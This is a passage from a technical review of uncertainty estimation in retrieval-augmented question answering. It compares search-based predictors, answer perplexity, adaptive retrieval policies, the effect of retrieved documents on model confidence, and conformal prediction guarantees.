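Most of the predictors were available before the model answered. Five came from search research: NQC, the top retrieval score, BERT-QPP, and two measures of how close together the retrieved documents lie in a dense retriever's embedding space. Context perplexity measures how unlikely the documents' text is under the language model, given the question. The document-quality measures were standard readability formulas and a model that rates a passage without using a query. The answer's perplexity was available only after generation.

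No single search predictor worked best throughout. NQC's Spearman correlation with answer quality was 0.12 for E5 but −0.13 for MonoT5. Combining the predictors gave these correlations when the model received two documents:

| Predictors | Usefulness: BM25, MonoT5, E5 | Answer quality: BM25, MonoT5, E5 |
|---|---|---|
| Five search predictors | 0.21, 0.20, 0.22 | 0.25, 0.29, 0.30 |
| The same, with context perplexity | 0.24, 0.20, 0.21 | 0.28, 0.30, 0.31 |
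| The same, with document quality and readability | 0.24, 0.24, 0.21 | 0.29, 0.33, 0.31 |
| Answer perplexity alone | 0.15, 0.14, 0.15 | 0.30, 0.26, 0.29 |
| Search predictors and answer perplexity | 0.24, 0.23, 0.25 | 0.35, 0.36, 0.39 |
| Everything | 0.25, 0.26, 0.25 | 0.37, 0.39, 0.40 |

Document quality and readability added at most 0.03, and nothing with E5. Answer perplexity added much more to the prediction of answer quality, up to 0.10 on top of the search predictors. The search predictors and answer perplexity are about equally good on their own and partly independent, so they work better together. The best result, 0.40, is still only about 0.27 on tau's scale.

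With E5, the predictors available before generation got worse as the number of documents rose from two to ten, while answer perplexity got better. At ten documents, answer perplexity alone was nearly as good as all the predictors combined. Search predictors score the documents separately or as a set of points, so they may be a poor guide to how a model will use one long text made from all of them.

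Usefulness was harder to predict than answer quality. It depends on the answers written with and without documents, but none of the predictors used the one written without them. This seems an important omission, because documents can't improve an answer that is already perfect. Dado and colleagues did use the model's uncertainty with and without documents to predict the benefit of retrieval.

### Whether relevant documents lead to good answers

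On average, better search leads to better answers. In the Glasgow experiments, the average answer score rose from 0.33 with BM25 to 0.40 with MonoT5 and 0.48 with E5. The positive correlations in the table also suggest that questions with better search results tend to get better answers.

But a relevant document can make a model's answer worse. When Tian and colleagues asked Llama who had won the most MVP awards in the NBA, it correctly named Kareem Abdul-Jabbar. It no longer answered correctly when it received a passage that human assessors had marked as relevant. The passage described a player who had won the award a record six times but didn't name him. A person judging relevance could reasonably accept this passage because it describes the right player.

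A model can also answer incorrectly even when the retrieved passages appear useful. *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* (2025) describes a predictor that estimates how useful each passage will be to a particular model. In one example, the predictor gave high scores to the passages for a trivia question, but Gemma 2 9B still named the wrong magazine.

Tian and colleagues tested predicted relevance, not human judgments, so the low correlations don't show that relevance itself matters little. If a predictor has a correlation of 0.5 with true relevance, and true relevance has a correlation of 0.6 with answer quality, the predictor's correlation with answer quality would be about 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3, provided that relevance is the only link between them. That is close to what they found. Better predictors of relevance could help, but in this example even a perfect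 one would only reach 0.6.

Relevance probably matters most when the model doesn't know the answer. Researchers could check this by calculating the correlations separately for questions the model answers correctly from memory and those it doesn't. Until then, the evidence supports using predicted relevance as one input to a prediction of answer quality, but not as a substitute for that prediction.

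### Deciding whether to search

In adaptive retrieval, a system searches only when it predicts that the model needs documents. The largest comparison, *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025), tested 35 methods with Llama 3.1 8B and BM25. Eight were elaborate systems designed for adaptive retrieval, and 27 were general uncertainty scores such as token entropy and agreement among samples. With the uncertainty scores, the model answers from memory first, and a simple classifier uses the score to decide whether to search once and answer again.

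The tests used 500 questions from each of six datasets. The first three in the table mostly need one fact, and the last three need several. The figures are percentages of right answers:

| Policy | Natural Questions | SQuAD | TriviaQA | 2Wiki | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 44.6 | 17.6 | 63.6 | 31.8 | 28.6 | 10.6 |
| Always search once | 49.6 | 31.2 | 61.0 | 37.4 | 41.0 | 10.0 |
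| Best uncertainty score | 51.2 | 31.8 | 66.2 | 38.4 | 41.4 | 10.4 |
| Best elaborate system | 49.6 | 29.8 | 66.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 14.0 |
| Perfect estimator | 60.8 | 36.0 | 73.6 | 50.0 | 46.0 | 16.4 |

On single-fact questions, the best uncertainty scores matched or slightly beat the elaborate systems. They used 1.3 to 2.0 model calls per question, compared with 2.0 to 4.3 for the best elaborate systems and over 50 for the system that used the most. However, these counts seem to leave out the extra samples that the agreement methods need. Token entropy needs only one answer, so its low count is more certain.

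Moskvoretskii and colleagues describe the two groups as comparable on the harder questions, but the elaborate systems were 7 points better on 2Wiki. One of them, DRAGIN, rewrites its queries and searches several times, which helps with questions that need several facts. Better decisions about when to search probably don't explain the gap. DRAGIN had the highest accuracy of all on TriviaQA and 2Wiki, yet its AUROCs for detecting whether the model could answer without searching were 0.52 and 0.46, about the same as guessing.

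The table also shows how often searching corrects a wrong answer and how often it replaces a right answer with a wrong one. The perfect estimator searches exactly when the model would be wrong from memory. Its accuracy therefore exceeds that of never searching by the share of questions that searching corrects, and exceeds that of always searching by the share that searching gets wrong after the model had them right. On Natural Questions, searching corrected 16.2% of answers and made 11.2% wrong. On TriviaQA it corrected 10.0% and made 12.6% wrong, so always searching lowered accuracy.

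The best uncertainty score gained an average of 1.0 point over the better of the two fixed policies, while the perfect estimator gained 8.2. The uncertainty scores achieved about an eighth of the possible gain, much like language model routers. This somewhat overstates their benefit, because the table shows the best of 27 scores on each dataset, and one point is only five questions. On SQuAD, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, the best scores triggered a search for at least 96% of the questions, so using them was almost the same as always searching.

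When the researchers moved the classifiers to another dataset, answer accuracy mostly fell by less than 4%. The classifiers became much worse at detecting what the model knew in some cases, and they tended to trigger more searches. Extra searches can hide a classifier's poor predictions if searching rarely makes answers worse.

Uncertainty measured before the search is informative. In *Decide Then Retrieve* (2026), models answering from memory were far more accurate on questions with low uncertainty, on all five datasets tested. Using the same scores becomes a problem once the documents are in the prompt.

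### How documents change a model's confidence

A model should become more confident when a document supports its correct answer. *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (2026) tested this on questions that models answered correctly both with and without relevant documents. The documents significantly raised average token log-probability, a measure of confidence, in seven of 12 combinations of model and dataset, but in none of the three that used Natural Questions.

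One problem is that useless documents can also raise a model's confidence. Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, measured seven uncertainty scores for two older models with 7 billion parameters each. On questions about people and things of varying popularity, Mistral's average semantic entropy was 5.66 without documents, 3.73 with an irrelevant document and 3.26 with a relevant one. Their version of semantic entropy uses the probabilities of the answers, so it can exceed the maximum possible when answers are simply counted. The irrelevant document therefore produced most of the fall in uncertainty that the relevant one did.

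Soudani and colleagues set out five conditions that a good score should satisfy when a system adds documents. They checked these by comparing the answers before and after with reference answers. For Llama 2 on the same questions, the average semantic entropy changed as follows. The first four rows use documents from a dense retriever:

| Answer after adding documents | Uncertainty should | Actual change |
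|---|---|---|
| Still right | Fall | 3.79 to 3.16 |
| Still wrong | Rise | 4.10 to 3.38 |
| Changed from wrong to right | Fall | 5.09 to 3.01 |
| Changed from right to wrong | Rise | 4.19 to 3.41 |
| Unchanged, with an irrelevant document | Stay the same | 3.90 to 4.32 |

Uncertainty fell in all of the first four cases, including the two where it should have risen. The last row complicates the claim that irrelevant text makes models more confident, because an irrelevant document made Llama 2 slightly less certain when its answer stayed the same. Its average uncertainty over all the questions still fell from 4.86 to 4.37, so the fall must have come from questions on which the answer changed. The model may have taken a new answer from the document, or it may have replied every time that the document didn't contain the answer, which would look like strong agreement among its replies.

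The researchers then multiplied the scores by a correction factor. In the best version, a small fact-checking model estimates how well the documents support the answer, from 0 to 1. The factor is 0.2 if the documents fully support the answer and it hasn't changed, and 1.2 if they support neither answer and the two differ. The correction raised semantic entropy's AUROC for Llama 2 from 0.67 to 0.76 on Natural Questions, from 0.73 to 0.80 on TriviaQA and from 0.64 to 0.72 on the popularity questions.

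Soudani and colleagues see this as evidence for their conditions, since scores that satisfied them more often also had higher AUROCs. But on two of the three datasets, the correction did not make semantic entropy rise more often when the answer stayed wrong. The correction factor depends almost entirely on whether the documents support the final answer, so the improvement may come mainly from adding a judge rather than from repairing the uncertainty score.

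Stated confidence has similar problems. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, asked four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to answer with three retrieved passages and give a percentage. Average calibration errors were between 41 and 58 points. To find the cause, the researchers gave two of the models one passage containing the answer, then added two unhelpful passages of a single kind. For Llama 3.1 8B on two datasets:

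| Added passages | Stated confidence | Relative fall in AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | Rose | 8.6% |
| On the right subject but without the answer | Rose | 4.6% |
| Supporting a wrong answer | About the same | 9.1% |

Passages that supported a wrong answer harmed calibration most, because the model made more mistakes but stayed just as confident. Liu and colleagues used another language model to write the unhelpful passages, so real search results may have a different effect. They also trained models on about 2,000 examples to label each passage before answering, which reduced calibration errors on both familiar and new datasets.

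Adding irrelevant text to the prompt can lower a model's confidence. *URAG* (2026) added ten random documents to the ten that each search had returned. On two of three sets of tasks, both accuracy and certainty fell sharply for most of the RAG methods. On the third, where the model already did well without documents, the extra text made little difference. The effect therefore depends on the task and probably on the measure of confidence, so a confidence threshold chosen without documents may be wrong once the prompt includes them.

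### Guarantees from conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns confidence scores into a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Suppose we want a probability of 90% and have 99 questions with known answers. For each question, we record the system's confidence score for the right answer, and we use the tenth lowest score as a threshold. For a new question, we keep every candidate answer that scores at or above the threshold.

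If the new question comes from the same source as the 99, the confidence score of its right answer is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions among the other 99 scores. Only the lowest ten positions are below the threshold, so the set contains the right answer at least 90% of the time. This is true even if the scores are a poor guide to correctness, but the sets are then large and less useful.

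The main assumption is exchangeability, which means that the new question could swap places with any of the 99 without changing the probabilities. A change in the subject, collection, search system or language model can break this assumption. The guarantee is also an average, so a system could be right 98% of the time on common questions and 50% on rare ones and still reach 90% overall.

The right answer also has to be among the candidates. If the candidates are sampled from a model and the right answer is missing for 15% of questions, no threshold can reach 90% coverage. Conformal prediction therefore doesn't solve the problem of a model that repeats the same error in every sample.

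A RAG system can split its permitted error rate between retrieval and generation. If the retrieved set misses the needed document at most 5% of the time, and the answer set misses the right answer at most 5% of the time when that document was retrieved, the system fails at most 10% of the time. *TRAQ* (2023) applied conformal prediction to both stages in this way. This bounds the total error rate, but it doesn't identify which stage failed on a particular question.

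### What each part still needs

Detecting gaps in the collection requires a method that can distinguish missing content from a badly worded query, and that works for dense retrievers, which always return something. Predicting search failure requires estimating how useful the documents will be to the particular model that reads them. That estimate should include how likely the model is to be right without them, since even a good search adds little, and may do harm, when the model would have answered correctly anyway.

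Checking whether the documents support the answer looks like the most promising addition to the model's uncertainty score. It could catch the assistant that gives the limit for copper, and the one that repeats the old limit when the documents give the new one. But the check relies on the documents being right, so the old limit would pass if the search had returned an outdated regulation.

The hardest case is a conflict between the documents and the model's memory. Soudani and colleagues assume the documents are true, so a model that contradicts them should become less certain. Liu and colleagues assume nobody can reliably tell whether a document is true, and train the model to fall back on its own knowledge when the passages include a false one. In the water company's case, a model that fell back on memory would give the old limit. A predictor for this case would have to estimate which source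 is more likely right, perhaps from the document's date and publisher and from how often the fact changes. Neither retrieval scores nor token probabilities contain that information directly.
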